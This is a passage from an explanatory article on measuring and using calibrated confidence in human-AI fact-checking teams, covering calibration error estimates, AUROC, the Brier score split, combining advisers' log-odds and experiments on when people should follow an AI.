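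Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, extended this work to questions with more than two possible answers, which give forecasters another way to cheat. Suppose a fact-checker believes a claim has a 1/2 chance of being misleading, a 1/3 chance of being false and a 1/6 chance of being true. The honest answer is "misleading" with 50% confidence. But answering "false" with 33% confidence is equally well calibrated, and luck adds less to the error, since 1/3 × 2/3 is less than 1/2 × 1/2. Applying a truthful two-answer measure to the confidence alone would therefore reward the worse verdict. The researchers fixed this by adding a small penalty equal to the share of wrong answers divided by N. The problem doesn't arise with only two possible answers, because a fact-checker who chose the less likely one would have to report at least 50% confidence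 in it.

They also tested how the number of bins affects comparisons between models, using many versions of one image classifier saved at different stages of training. With 2,000 bins, versions that made fewer mistakes nearly always had a lower ECE (rank correlation 0.97). With 20 bins there was no relationship, and with five it was slightly reversed (−0.28). With a truthful measure applied to every possible answer, not just the top one, the correlation stayed between 0.88 and 0.99 across bin counts. But the researchers had already recalibrated all of these models, and they caution that the guarantees may not hold for language models that are still poorly calibrated after training.

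### Replacing the bins with a fitted model

The ECE includes spurious error because it uses the same answers both to estimate each bin's accuracy and to measure the gap between accuracy and confidence. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduced a measure of the same name that avoids this by dividing the answers into five parts. It uses four parts to fit a model that predicts accuracy from confidence, tests the model on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing.

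The method uses only the direction of the fitted model's prediction. If the model predicts overconfidence at a given confidence level, each test answer at that level scores confidence minus outcome. If it predicts underconfidence, the score is outcome minus confidence. V-ECE is the average score. For the fact-checker's answers at 95%, the fitted model should predict overconfidence, so a right answer scores −0.05 and a wrong one scores 0.95. Since 80% of these answers are right, the average is 0.8 × (−0.05) + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.15, which equals the gap in the table.

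If the fitted model gets the direction wrong, the score falls below the true gap. If the fact-checker is perfectly calibrated, the scores average zero whatever the model predicts. V-ECE therefore tends to underestimate the gap, whereas ECE tends to overestimate it. The same calculation can report overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

Berta and colleagues tested their method, V-ECE, on the predictions of 176 two-answer classifiers, replacing the real outcomes with artificial ones drawn from known probabilities. Most methods that used the same answers for fitting and measuring overestimated the true error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of V-ECE. But V-ECE was no more accurate overall than an ordinary ECE with 15 equal-count bins. It clearly beat all four alternatives on questions with three or more possible answers, though its estimates were typically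 only about 70% of the true error on the usual distance measures. The smallest set they tested had 915 answers, so it's unclear how well V-ECE would work on a fact-checker's 200.

### Rules for a team checking its own members

For true-or-false claims and a few hundred answers, about five equal-count bins can be enough, or one bin per confidence value if a member uses only a few values. The team should choose the bins before seeing which answers were right, because otherwise it may pick the ones that make calibration look best. The diagram should show the number of answers and a 95% interval for each point. Xenopoulos and colleagues note that two diagrams can look identical but have very different ECEs if their answers are concentrated in different bins.

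The team can check whether a member's ECE could be due to luck by simulating a calibrated member. A computer marks each answer right with a probability equal to its stated confidence, calculates the ECE, and repeats this a thousand times. If the member's ECE is higher than 95% of the simulated ones, luck is an unlikely explanation. This is safer than the common practice of resampling the real answers to get an interval for the ECE. *Chinese Decision* warns that resampling pushes the ECE upwards, and uses such intervals only to compare models.

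The number of answers a team needs depends on what it wants to know. The table gives approximate totals, assuming 70% accuracy for the whole list and allowing for the worst case in the bins:

| Margin of error (95% interval) | Answers needed for average overconfidence | Answers needed for each of five equal-count bins, in total |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 80 | 480 |
| ±5 points | 320 | 1,900 |
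| ±2 points | 2,000 | 12,000 |

Measuring average overconfidence takes much less data than checking each bin, so it makes sense to start there. The 200 claims were enough to show that the fact-checker was overconfident by 11 points, give or take 6, even though three of the five bins were inconclusive. The totals for the bins are similar to those Roelofs and colleagues found when they simulated detecting miscalibration of any shape. With fewer than 500 answers, they could reliably detect only a calibration error above 10%, and detecting a 2% error took more than 10,000 answers.

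A team needs these numbers for each subject it wants to check separately. It also needs more answers if many of its claims come from the same source, since its verdicts on them may be right or wrong together. *Chinese Decision* therefore resamples whole source records instead of single questions when calculating margins of error.

The human member usually takes longer to produce enough answers. At ten claims a day, a fact-checker needs more than six working weeks to reach 320 answers and about nine months to reach 1,900. An AI model could answer 1,900 claims in a day, but the team should use recent ones. The model may have seen the verdicts on older claims during training, which would make it look more accurate than it will be on new work.

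## Calibration compared with the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones

A calibrated fact-checker who reports 69% confidence in every verdict doesn't help an editor choose which verdicts to print. This fact-checker lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Psychologists also call it metacognitive sensitivity, and meteorologists call it resolution.

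The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right answer and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of these bets you would win, counting a tie as half a win. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

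The 200 answers used earlier to check calibration contain 138 right and 62 wrong ones, which make 8,556 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If each answer is given its bin's mean confidence, the right answer has the higher confidence in 4,333 pairs and the two tie in 1,780. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (4,333 + 890) / 8,556, or 0.61, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.53 to 0.69. This fact-checker's confidence therefore carries only a little information about which answers are right.

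*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* calculates the same number in another way, which gives AUROC its name. For each cut-off, it plots the share of right answers above the cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it. At a cut-off of 80%, for example, the fact-checker keeps 60% of the right answers and 44% of the wrong ones. The points for all the cut-offs form a curve, and AUROC is the area under it.

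AUROC can measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but machine-learning papers more often use it to measure how well a model separates two kinds of case, such as true claims and false ones. Li and Steyvers (2025) warn in *Beyond Accuracy* that these are different quantities.

### Each property without the other

The constant 69% forecaster has an AUROC of 0.5, because it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence. A fact-checker who is also right 69% of the time, but says 99% whenever the verdict is right and 90% whenever it is wrong, has an AUROC of 1 and terrible calibration. Average confidence is 96%, 27 points too high, and the 90% verdicts are all wrong. Yet an editor who knew the pattern could print every 99% verdict, reverse every 90% one, and get them all right.

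Real models fall between these extremes. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed published results and found that AUROC for language models on factual questions mostly lies between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers also meant withholding 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the share of right answers lost was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. Xu and colleagues likewise found datasets on which their AI's confidence looked much the same for right and wrong answers.

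Accuracy also limits how much discrimination is possible. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give the case of someone who is purely guessing between two options. Half of the answers are right, but only by fluke, so there is nothing for confidence to pick up on. More generally, someone who always chooses the likeliest of K options is right at least 1/K of the time at every confidence level. With accuracy a, that limits AUROC to:

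1 − (1 − a) / (2a(K − 1))

For true-or-false claims, the limit on AUROC is 0.59 at 55% accuracy, 0.78 at 69% and 0.94 at 90%. Only someone who is certain about some claims and guesses at the rest can reach it. The fact-checker who says 90% only when wrong is therefore purely theoretical, since anyone who could tell that a true-or-false verdict was wrong would change it. AUROC is also a slightly unfair way to compare a 60%-accurate human with a 90%-accurate AI, because the human's limit is lower. Fleming and Lau recommend also measuring discrimination relative to what a person's accuracy allows, which they call metacognitive efficiency.

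### Murphy's split of the Brier score

The Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, combines calibration and discrimination in one number. Lower is better. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split it into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

- calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × (confidence_b − accuracy_b)²
- resolution = Σ (n_b / N) × (accuracy_b − overall accuracy)²
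- uncertainty = overall accuracy × (1 − overall accuracy)

Calibration error is a squared version of the ECE. Resolution measures how much accuracy in the bins differs from overall accuracy, and it is zero if every bin is equally accurate. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy. The split into these three terms is exact if every answer in a bin has the same confidence.

For the 200 answers, the Brier score is 0.0148 − 0.0072 + 0.2139, or about 0.222. The fact-checker would have got a better score of 0.214 with the same accuracy by saying 69% every time, because both calibration error and resolution would then be zero. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) tests whether forecasts are useful by checking that resolution is larger than calibration error, but here it is only about half as large.

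The fact-checker's confidence still has some value. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition* shows that replacing each confidence with the accuracy of its bin would improve the score by exactly the calibration error. Resolution is how much better these recalibrated numbers would score than a constant forecast. Recalibration lowers the fact-checker's score to 0.207, which is better than 0.214.

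That figure is too optimistic an estimate, because the same 200 answers were used to learn the correction and to test it. If the accuracies in the table were the true ones, a correction learned from 200 answers would score about 0.212 on new claims, on average. Chance also inflates resolution. A fact-checker that couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones would still show a resolution of about 0.004 over five bins like these, more than half of this fact-checker's resolution.

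The Brier score can also rank two checkers in the wrong order for an editor's purposes. The fact-checker who says 99% when right and 90% when wrong scores 0.251, which is worse than the constant forecaster's 0.214. Recalibration would bring the fact-checker's score to a perfect 0 but leave the constant forecaster's unchanged.

Resolution and AUROC usually give the same ranking of who discriminates better, but resolution doesn't depend on whether higher confidence goes with right or wrong answers. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that a forecaster who is always exactly wrong has the highest possible resolution. Similarly, someone who gave 60% confidence to every right verdict and 90% to every wrong one would have maximal resolution and an AUROC of 0.

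### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration requires only a record of past answers, which lets the editor read the fact-checker's "95%" as "80%" without learning anything new about the claims.

Recalibration does not improve discrimination, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If recalibration turns 95% into 80% and 85% into 70%, the answers keep their ranking and AUROC stays the same. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (Manokhin, 2026) states this as a theorem for any recalibration that never reverses the order. Strictly, the theorem also requires different confidences to stay different, because merging two levels creates ties, which can slightly raise or lower AUROC.

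Manokhin's data on 30 prediction tasks fit this well, although they concern AUROC in its machine-learning sense. Recalibrating XGBoost, a popular and badly calibrated type of classifier, cut its average miscalibration by 86% on the measure used and lowered its AUROC by only 0.6%. CatBoost was already fairly well calibrated, and recalibrating it made its Brier score about 2% worse. Meteorologists hold the same view. Zhu and Ebert write that statistical correction can always fix calibration but can't improve resolution.

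There are two ways around this. One is to reverse the order of the confidences, which would help a fact-checker who says 60% when right and 90% when wrong. The other is to use information besides the confidence itself. The earlier fact-checker, whose 80% confidence meant 92% accuracy on sport and 68% on medicine, has an AUROC of 0.5 because the confidence is the same for every claim. If the editor corrects the 80% separately for each subject, the AUROC rises to 0.69, because the subject of a claim helps predict whether the fact-checker is right. According to Li and Steyvers, better discrimination in an AI model typically requires changing the model's design or training.

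### When to follow the AI

How much discrimination helps a team depends on how accurate its members are. Li and Steyvers worked this out for a simple case, in which a human has the same confidence in every answer and is perfectly calibrated. The AI's confidence varies, and the human knows how often the AI is right at each level. The human's best policy is to follow the AI when its confidence is above a switch-point, the level at which the two are equally accurate, and to ignore it otherwise.

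The resulting accuracy depends on the human's accuracy h, the AI's accuracy a, and the distance d between the AI's average confidence on right answers and on wrong ones. Li and Steyvers measure confidence in log-odds, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), assume it follows a normal distribution for each kind of answer, and express d in standard deviations.

joint accuracy = h × [a × Φ(r) + (1 − a) × Φ(r + d)] + a × [1 − Φ(r)]

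where r = (logit(h) − logit(a)) / d − d/2, and AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Φ(r) is the share of the AI's right answers that fall below the switch-point, and Φ(r + d) is the share of its wrong answers that do. The expression in square brackets after h is therefore the share of questions that the human decides.

For a human who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 66% of the time with an AUROC of 0.76, d is about 1 and r is about −0.76, so 22% of the AI's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones fall below the switch-point. The human decides 0.66 × 0.22 + 0.34 × 0.60, or 35% of the questions, and the joint accuracy is 0.60 × 0.35 + 0.66 × 0.78, or about 72%. The table compares this AI with three others, all paired with the same human.

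| AI's accuracy | AI's AUROC | Questions on which the human follows the AI | AI's accuracy on those | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 100% | 66% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 65% | 79% | 72% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 65% | 97% | 84% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 54% | 96% | 80% |

The AI in the last row is less accurate than the human and much less accurate than the other AIs, but the human does better with it than with either of the first two. Li and Steyvers call this an inversion. An inversion can't happen if the human is only guessing, because the best policy is then to follow the AI every time, so only the AI's accuracy matters.

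The model's assumptions favor the team. Real people are often miscalibrated, don't know exactly how often an AI is right at each confidence level, and don't apply a switch-point consistently, so Li and Steyvers describe their results as an upper bound. The formula also assumes the human is equally accurate whether the AI is right or wrong. If both tend to fail on the same questions, the human will be less than 60% accurate on the questions the AI hands over.

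In fact-checking, an AI's accuracy also limits its discrimination. An AI that picks the likelier of "true" and "false" and is right 66% of the time can't have an AUROC above 0.74. At best, it would be certain about 32% of the claims and guess at the rest, which would give a joint accuracy of about 73% with this human. For an AI that is right 55% of the time, the highest joint accuracy is 64%, not 80%. The last two rows of the table are possible only for questions with dozens of possible answers, such as "In which year did this happen?"

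### Tests with images and coloured dots

Li and Steyvers, in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, first tried the model on existing data. People and image classifiers had sorted 1,200 photographs, distorted by noise, into 16 categories. The researchers formed 4,000 pairs, each with one person and one classifier, and allowed the human's confidence to vary. They replaced each confidence level with the person's or classifier's accuracy at that level, then chose the answer with the higher accuracy.

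Predicted and actual joint accuracy correlated at 0.92. Pairs did better when the AI was better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and the human's ability to do this with their own answers mattered about as much. But the AI's ability had only about half the predicted effect (a regression coefficient of 0.07, compared with a predicted 0.15). No person saw an AI's answer in this test, so it supports the arithmetic but doesn't show whether people can use such a signal themselves.

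For *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers recruited 110 people online and showed each of them 100 three-second animations of moving dots in four colours. Participants had to name the most common colour, which had 150 dots, while the others had 100 each. They gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw an AI assistant's answer and confidence, and could then change their minds. After every trial they learned the correct answer. Each person worked with one of five assistants, whose accuracy and AUROC the researchers had set.

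| AI's accuracy | AI's AUROC | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

The last column applies the formula above to each group's accuracy before advice. In every group, people's actual accuracy after advice was within four points of the result. With equally accurate assistants, accuracy after advice rose from 67% to 78% as AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.99. It also reached 78% with the 55%-accurate assistant, significantly higher than with the three 66%-accurate assistants that had lower AUROCs. So the inversion happens with real people, who had no formula and weren't told where to switch.

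However, participants got feedback after every trial, which let them learn how informative each assistant's confidence was. A fact-checker may wait weeks to find out whether a verdict was right, or may never find out. An AI that chooses the most likely of four colours also cannot reach an AUROC of 0.99 at these levels of accuracy. The limit is 0.91 at 66% accuracy and 0.86 at 55%. The comparison between AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.89 is more realistic, and the gain there was six points.

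### Where calibration comes in

The formula for joint accuracy does not depend on whether the AI is calibrated, because the human is assumed to know how often the AI is right at each level of confidence and so can mentally correct the AI's stated confidence. Calibration does matter when the human lacks that knowledge.

Suppose the AI with 66% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.76 overstates the odds that each answer is right by a factor of 2.7, so that its answers at 80% confidence are right only 60% of the time. A 60%-accurate human who knows this switches to the AI's answer when its stated confidence is above 80%, and the team still gets 72% right. A human who believes the stated confidence switches above 60%, accepting some answers with only a 36% chance of being right, and joint accuracy falls to just under 70%. If the AI were perfectly calibrated but gave 66% confidence on every answer, the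 team could get at most 66% right, however well the human understood the AI's confidence.

Calibration is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a teammate's confidence to be useful. It lets people interpret the confidence without knowing the teammate's record, but people who have a good record can interpret even miscalibrated confidence. The confidence must also discriminate between right and wrong answers. If it is the same for both, recalibrating the number alone won't help people tell them apart.

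## The argument that a joint decision needs calibrated confidence

If a person who knows a teammate's record can make good use of miscalibrated confidence, it isn't obvious why so many researchers think joint decisions need calibration. The case for it has four premises:

1. On each claim, the team should take the answer that is more likely to be right.
2. The teammates' stated confidence is the team's main evidence, claim by claim, of which answer that is.
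3. The team can compare or weigh two confidences only on a common scale tied to accuracy.
4. Calibration supplies that scale.

These premises show that calibration is one way to obtain a common scale. They don't show that it is the only way, so they don't establish the usual conclusion that confidence is useful to a joint decision only if it is calibrated. Several of the objections to the argument are versions of this point.

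### The rule for two calibrated teammates

The argument leads to an exact rule for two calibrated teammates if each claim is either true or false, true and false are equally likely before anyone checks, and one teammate's answer and confidence are independent of the other's, given whether the claim is true.

Suppose the fact-checker answers "true" with confidence h and the AI answers "false" with confidence a. If the fact-checker is calibrated, claims that get this response are true with odds of h to 1 − h. The odds were even beforehand, so by Bayes' rule the response must be h / (1 − h) times as likely for a true claim as for a false one. By the same reasoning, the AI's response is a / (1 − a) times as likely for a false claim as for a true one. Independent pieces of evidence multiply, which gives:

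odds that the fact-checker is right = [h / (1 − h)] ÷ [a / (1 − a)]

Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, with logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) as before:

- if they disagree, log-odds that the fact-checker is right = logit(h) − logit(a)
- if they agree, log-odds that both are right = logit(h) + logit(a)

The difference is positive exactly when h is larger than a. So when two calibrated teammates disagree, the team should follow the more confident one. (The derivation needs each teammate to be calibrated on "true" and "false" verdicts separately, not just on the two pooled.)

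Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, defend this rule for people who learn each other's opinions but not the evidence behind them. They trace the formula to an 1857 article by George Boole. The main alternative is simple averaging, which picks the same verdict when two teammates disagree but gives a very different confidence when they agree. In an example they take from the philosopher David Christensen, one doctor is 97% sure of a drug dosage and an equally qualified colleague independently arrives at 96%. Averaging would make the first doctor slightly less sure. Adding the log-odds gives over 99.8%, because the dosage is wrong only if both doctors made an unlikely mistake. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) discusses Dietrich's further point in the rule's favour, that for opinions about objective chances it has the effect of adding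 the other person's evidence to your own.

The plain rule assumes even starting odds, and it can give the wrong forecast when they are uneven. Easwaran and colleagues imagine friends planning a beach day in Southern California, where it is sunny 80% of the time. If each of them gives Saturday an 80% chance of sun, nobody has learned anything new and the joint forecast should stay at 80%, but the plain rule would raise it above 94%. For two people, dividing the combined odds by the starting odds corrects the error.

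When the starting odds are uneven, the more confident teammate can be the wrong one to follow. Suppose 80% of the claims on a list are true, the fact-checker says "true" with 70% confidence, and the AI says "false" with 60%. Under the corrected rule, the claim is 72% likely to be false. The fact-checker would have been 80% confident without checking, so being only 70% confident means the evidence they found counted against the claim.

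### A 70% human and a 90% AI

Suppose the starting odds are even again, the fact-checker is 70% confident that a claim is true, and the AI is 90% confident that it is false. Dividing the AI's odds of 9 to 1 by the fact-checker's 7 to 3 gives odds of 27 to 7 that the claim is false. The AI is right in 79% of such disagreements, so the team should follow it.

Suppose the AI is overconfident, and its "90%" answers are right only 60% of the time. Its real odds are 3 to 2, and the same division gives 9 to 14, or a 39% chance that the AI is right. A team that follows the rule will still choose the AI's answer, which is now the worse choice.

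| | AI's "90%" means 90% | AI's "90%" means 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims on which they disagree | 34% | 46% |
| AI right when they disagree | 79% | 39% |
| Shared verdict right when they agree | 95% | 78% |

Out of 100 claims at these confidence levels, the overconfident AI and the fact-checker disagree on 46. The AI is right on 18 of them and the fact-checker on 28. A team that follows the rule gets 60 of the 100 claims right, 10 fewer than the fact-checker would get right alone.

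When the two agree, the team expects to be right 95% of the time but is right 78% of the time. This overconfidence doesn't change the verdict, so it does harm only if someone acts on the 95% figure.

The AI's overconfidence harms the team's decisions in disagreements only because the fact-checker's 70% confidence lies between the AI's 60% accuracy and its 90% stated confidence. If the fact-checker had been 55% sure, following the AI would still have been the right choice, and if the fact-checker had been 95% sure, the team would have followed the fact-checker anyway. In general, miscalibration makes the team's decisions worse only when the partner's confidence falls between the AI's accuracy and its stated confidence.

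### Thresholds when errors have unequal costs

Cut-offs also arise with a single adviser, if some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose an editor has only the AI to go by and must decide whether to print a claim. Printing a false claim costs F, in corrections and complaints, and leaving out a true one costs T. If the claim has a probability p of being true, printing it costs (1 − p) × F on average and leaving it out costs p × T. The editor should therefore print it if

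p > F / (F + T)

If printing a false claim does four times as much harm (F = 4) as leaving out a true one (T = 1), the threshold for printing is 80%. Suppose the AI calls 100 claims true with 90% confidence. If it is calibrated, 90 of them are true, and the editor is right to print them all, because that does 40 units of harm and leaving them all out does 90. If only 60 are true, printing them all does 160 units of harm and leaving them all out does 60, so an editor who relies on the AI's stated confidence does nearly three times as much harm as one who leaves them out.

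If both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%. Both 90% and 60% are above that, so the editor would print either way and the miscalibration wouldn't matter.

When one mistake is worse than the other, the premise should also change to say that the team takes the action with the lowest expected loss, not the likelier answer. This editor, for example, shouldn't print a claim with a 78% chance of being true, even though it is probably true. The change strengthens the argument for calibration, because the team now needs accurate probabilities and not just the right ranking of answers. The earlier team that agreed on a verdict would print the claim, believing it 95% likely to be true, when the real chance is 78%, just below the threshold.

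Whenever stated confidence differs from accuracy, the threshold for acting falls between the two at some ratio of the harms from the two kinds of error. Anyone who takes the confidence at face value will then make the wrong decision. So taking stated confidence at face value gives the best decisions at every ratio of harms only if the confidence is calibrated.

An adviser can still be worth following without giving the best decisions. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) defines deferring to an expert as preferring to have any decision made for you using the expert's probabilities. For bets on a single claim, this requires less than calibration. For every threshold t, if you learn that the expert's probability for the claim is at least t, yours must then be at least t, and if you learn that it is at most t, yours must then be at most t. Each condition covers a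 range of the expert's probabilities, so an error at one level can be offset at another.

In an example from *Local Trust*, a blog post based on this work, Alice forecasts rain with a probability of 100%, 75%, 25% or 0%. She is calibrated except at 75%, where it rains only 70% of the time. Each day she can take a bet that wins 0.28 if it rains and loses 0.72 if it doesn't, so it is worth taking only if the chance of rain is above 72%. In a typical 15 days, Alice forecasts 100% once and 75% five times, and bets on all six days. She gains 0.28 on the certain day and loses an average of 0.02 on each of the other five, for a net gain of 0.18. Someone who knew only that it rains on 40% of days would never bet and would gain nothing.

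Alice does at least as well as this person whatever the stakes, but only just. If it had rained on 69% of her 75% days, she would have done worse on some bets. An AI that is right 60% of the time when it says "90%" is much further off, and it would need many correct answers at higher confidence to make up for it. Someone who knew about Alice's error would do better than her by betting only on the certain day.

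### Evidence other than confidence

Confidence may not be the team's main evidence, since a fact-checker can also read the AI's explanation, look up its track record, or notice that a claim is about a subject the AI handles badly. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) argue in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that teams need such evidence. Calibrated confidences do not in general show which kinds of case each teammate handles better, so a team that wants a guarantee has to learn this from data on how both perform.

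Track records and subjects, though, mostly distinguish between kinds of claim, not between claims of the same kind. According to Nalisnick and colleagues, routing by the features of a case still requires calibration, but in the rule that chooses between teammates. That rule has to estimate each teammate's chance of being right precisely enough to find the cases where one is better than the other. They show that this becomes impossible when the human relies on information that the system can't observe. For example, the text of a claim won't show that the fact-checker has just telephoned a witness, but the fact-checker's confidence might.

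Explanations vary from claim to claim, and some make confidence irrelevant. If the AI links to an official record, the fact-checker can open it and may be able to settle the question. But most explanations only make an answer more or less plausible, and the fact-checker still has to judge how plausible it is.

A more damaging problem for the premise is that confidence is sometimes no evidence that an answer is right. Xu and colleagues found this on tests of spotting deception, where the AI was about 20 percentage points more accurate than people on average. Across their tasks, even recalibrated confidence wasn't informative enough to reliably identify the cases where people would outperform the AI. The premise therefore holds only for teammates whose confidence tends to be higher when they are right than when they are wrong.

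### Distortions that the listener can correct

The objection with the largest consequences is that people can compare advisers' confidence on a common scale even when the advisers are not calibrated. Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, describe a student who needs help with an equation. Anna is 90% sure she can solve it and Emma is 70% sure. Both scored 70% on the last maths test, but Anna had expected 100% and Emma 60%. Allowing for this, Anna's chance is probably around 60% and Emma's around 80%, so the student should ask Emma. The student can use each classmate's record to convert her stated confidence to a scale tied to accuracy.

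The log-odds rule works just as well with corrected numbers. An editor who knows that the AI is right only 60% of the time when it reports 90% confidence enters 60%, follows the fact-checker's 70%, and is right in 61% of those disagreements instead of 39%.

A listener without an adviser's full record can still make a rough correction. Easwaran and colleagues discuss a basketball fan who is too optimistic about the Los Angeles Clippers. A friend might treat the fan's 60% as neutral, meaning that it carries no information about whether the team will win. If the friend starts at 50% and the fan says 80%, the friend should then move to 73%. The listener can also multiply an adviser's log-odds by a weight. A weight below 1 suits an overconfident adviser, and a weight of about 0.18 turns 90% into 60%. If an adviser is reliably wrong, as some people believe certain film critics are, the listener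 can reverse the opinion.

People can learn such corrections quickly under good conditions. In the experiment in *Learning to Trust*, 200 participants saw an AI's answer about moving dots along with its confidence, and judged whether the answer was right. The dots gave no clue, so participants could succeed only by learning what the confidence meant. The AI was right half the time, and after each of 50 trials participants found out whether their judgment was correct.

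| AI's confidence | Judgments correct, first 10 trials | Judgments correct, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, participants did as well with an overconfident or underconfident AI as with the standard one. Reversed confidence, where a higher number meant the AI was more likely to be wrong, was much harder to learn, and 44% of that group failed to learn it, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. The task was unusually easy to learn because the AI's confidence separated right from wrong answers so well that a perfect observer would have scored 97%.

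Stanciu and Fiser's own experiment was less encouraging. Their 60 participants watched two fictitious advisers make 120 judgments, and saw the correct answer each time along with regular summaries of each adviser's accuracy and average confidence. They then placed 60 bets, without feedback, on questions where the advisers disagreed. The researchers expected people to choose the adviser with the higher corrected confidence. The data did not support this, so having the information needed for the correction was evidently not enough for people to apply it. Calibration did have some effect, since more confident advisers had more influence only when they were also calibrated.

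A correction can also become wrong if the mix of subjects changes or the model is retrained. Many users will never have a long enough record to learn one.

This objection undermines the conclusion but not the common-scale premise. A team needs either calibrated confidence or a known correction for miscalibration, and the listener or the teammate can make that correction.

### Distortions that both teammates share

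Two teammates can be badly miscalibrated, and their stated confidence can still rank them correctly, if both distort it in the same way. Suppose each states odds three times too high. A fact-checker who is right 60% of the time then states 82%, and an AI that is right 75% of the time states 90%. When they disagree, the team correctly follows the AI. The joint probability is also correct in this case, because the factor of three cancels when the AI's odds are divided by the fact-checker's, leaving the true ratio of 2 to 1. Other shared distortions may make the joint probability wrong but still give the right ranking, provided that higher accuracy always goes with higher stated confidence.

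The common-scale premise is therefore too strong for teams that only want to settle disagreements between two members. They need a shared scale, but it doesn't have to be accurate.

Thresholds still fail, however, because an editor who prints claims rated above 80% will print those that this AI calls true with 90% confidence, and a quarter of them will be false. Agreement also becomes misleading, because the distortions multiply instead of cancelling. The stated figures imply that a shared verdict is right 98% of the time, but it is actually right 82% of the time.

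Adding a third teammate can also make the ranking wrong. Suppose two such fact-checkers each say "true" with 82% confidence, and the AI says "false" with 90%. Multiplying the fact-checkers' stated odds and dividing by the AI's gives "true" a 69% chance. The same calculation with the real odds gives it a 43% chance, so the team picks the less likely answer even though all three members distort their confidence in the same way.

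A shared scale that ignores accuracy can also be harmful. Researchers sometimes adjust two people's confidence so that both have the same average and spread. In *Does interaction matter?*, Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues (2014) found that this slightly helped pairs of similar ability but slightly hurt pairs of very different ability. They had predicted this, reasoning that differences in average confidence can reflect real differences in performance.

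### What calibration leaves out once the other answer is known

The premise that calibration supplies the scale is open to objection even when both teammates are perfectly calibrated, because calibration is an average over all the claims to which a teammate assigns a given confidence. An AI whose "90%" answers are right 90% of the time overall may do much worse on the ones that the fact-checker disputes. Peng and colleagues point out that only complete certainty is immune to this, because a calibrated teammate who states 100% is never wrong, even on disputed claims. They prove that, because of this problem, nearly every fixed rule for combining calibrated confidences will sometimes do worse than the less accurate teammate.

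The log-odds rule deals with this by assuming independence. The AI's 90% becomes 79% when the fact-checker disagrees and 95% when the fact-checker agrees, and these average to 90%. Without independence, those adjustments can be wrong. If both teammates take their 80% from the same encyclopedia article, the rule counts the article twice and gives 94% instead of the correct 80%.

Nalisnick and colleagues show that the version of Bayes' rule that combines the AI's probabilities with the human's bare verdict preserves the AI's calibration, if the two are suitably independent, but not the human's. The formula treats a verdict of "true" the same way whether the fact-checker was 55% or 95% sure, so the joint probability is too high in the first case and too low in the second. They also prove that independence fails as the AI approaches the best possible predictor, which makes the joint probabilities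 increasingly miscalibrated.

The reply is to require stronger calibration or collect more data. A teammate's confidence can be calibrated separately at each level of the other teammate's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. The AI's "90%" would then have to be right 90% of the time both when the fact-checker is sure and when the fact-checker is guessing. A related idea is to align the AI's confidence with people's confidence in their own predictions. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment of this kind can make it easier to learn how best to use the AI. Otherwise, the team needs records of how often each teammate is right when the two disagree, which separate records of the human and the AI can't provide.

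### Who needs calibrated confidence

The confidence number used in the decision has to be calibrated, and it may differ from the number the teammate states. The two are the same for anyone who takes confidence at face value, such as an automatic rule that follows whichever teammate states the higher number, a reader who sees an AI's "90%" for the first time, or a fact-checker who never finds out which verdicts were right. They need stated confidence to be calibrated because any gap between confidence and accuracy will produce wrong decisions whenever a threshold or a partner's confidence falls inside it. The harm depends on how often that happens. An editor who weighs all errors equally and has only one adviser may never notice the gap.

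An editor who can correct the AI's confidence can work with confidence that is miscalibrated, as long as it is always distorted in the same way. Two teammates who only want to settle their disagreements can manage if their confidence is distorted in the same way as each other's, but that is no longer enough when they have to decide whether the answer they chose is safe enough to print.

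## Evidence from pairs of people

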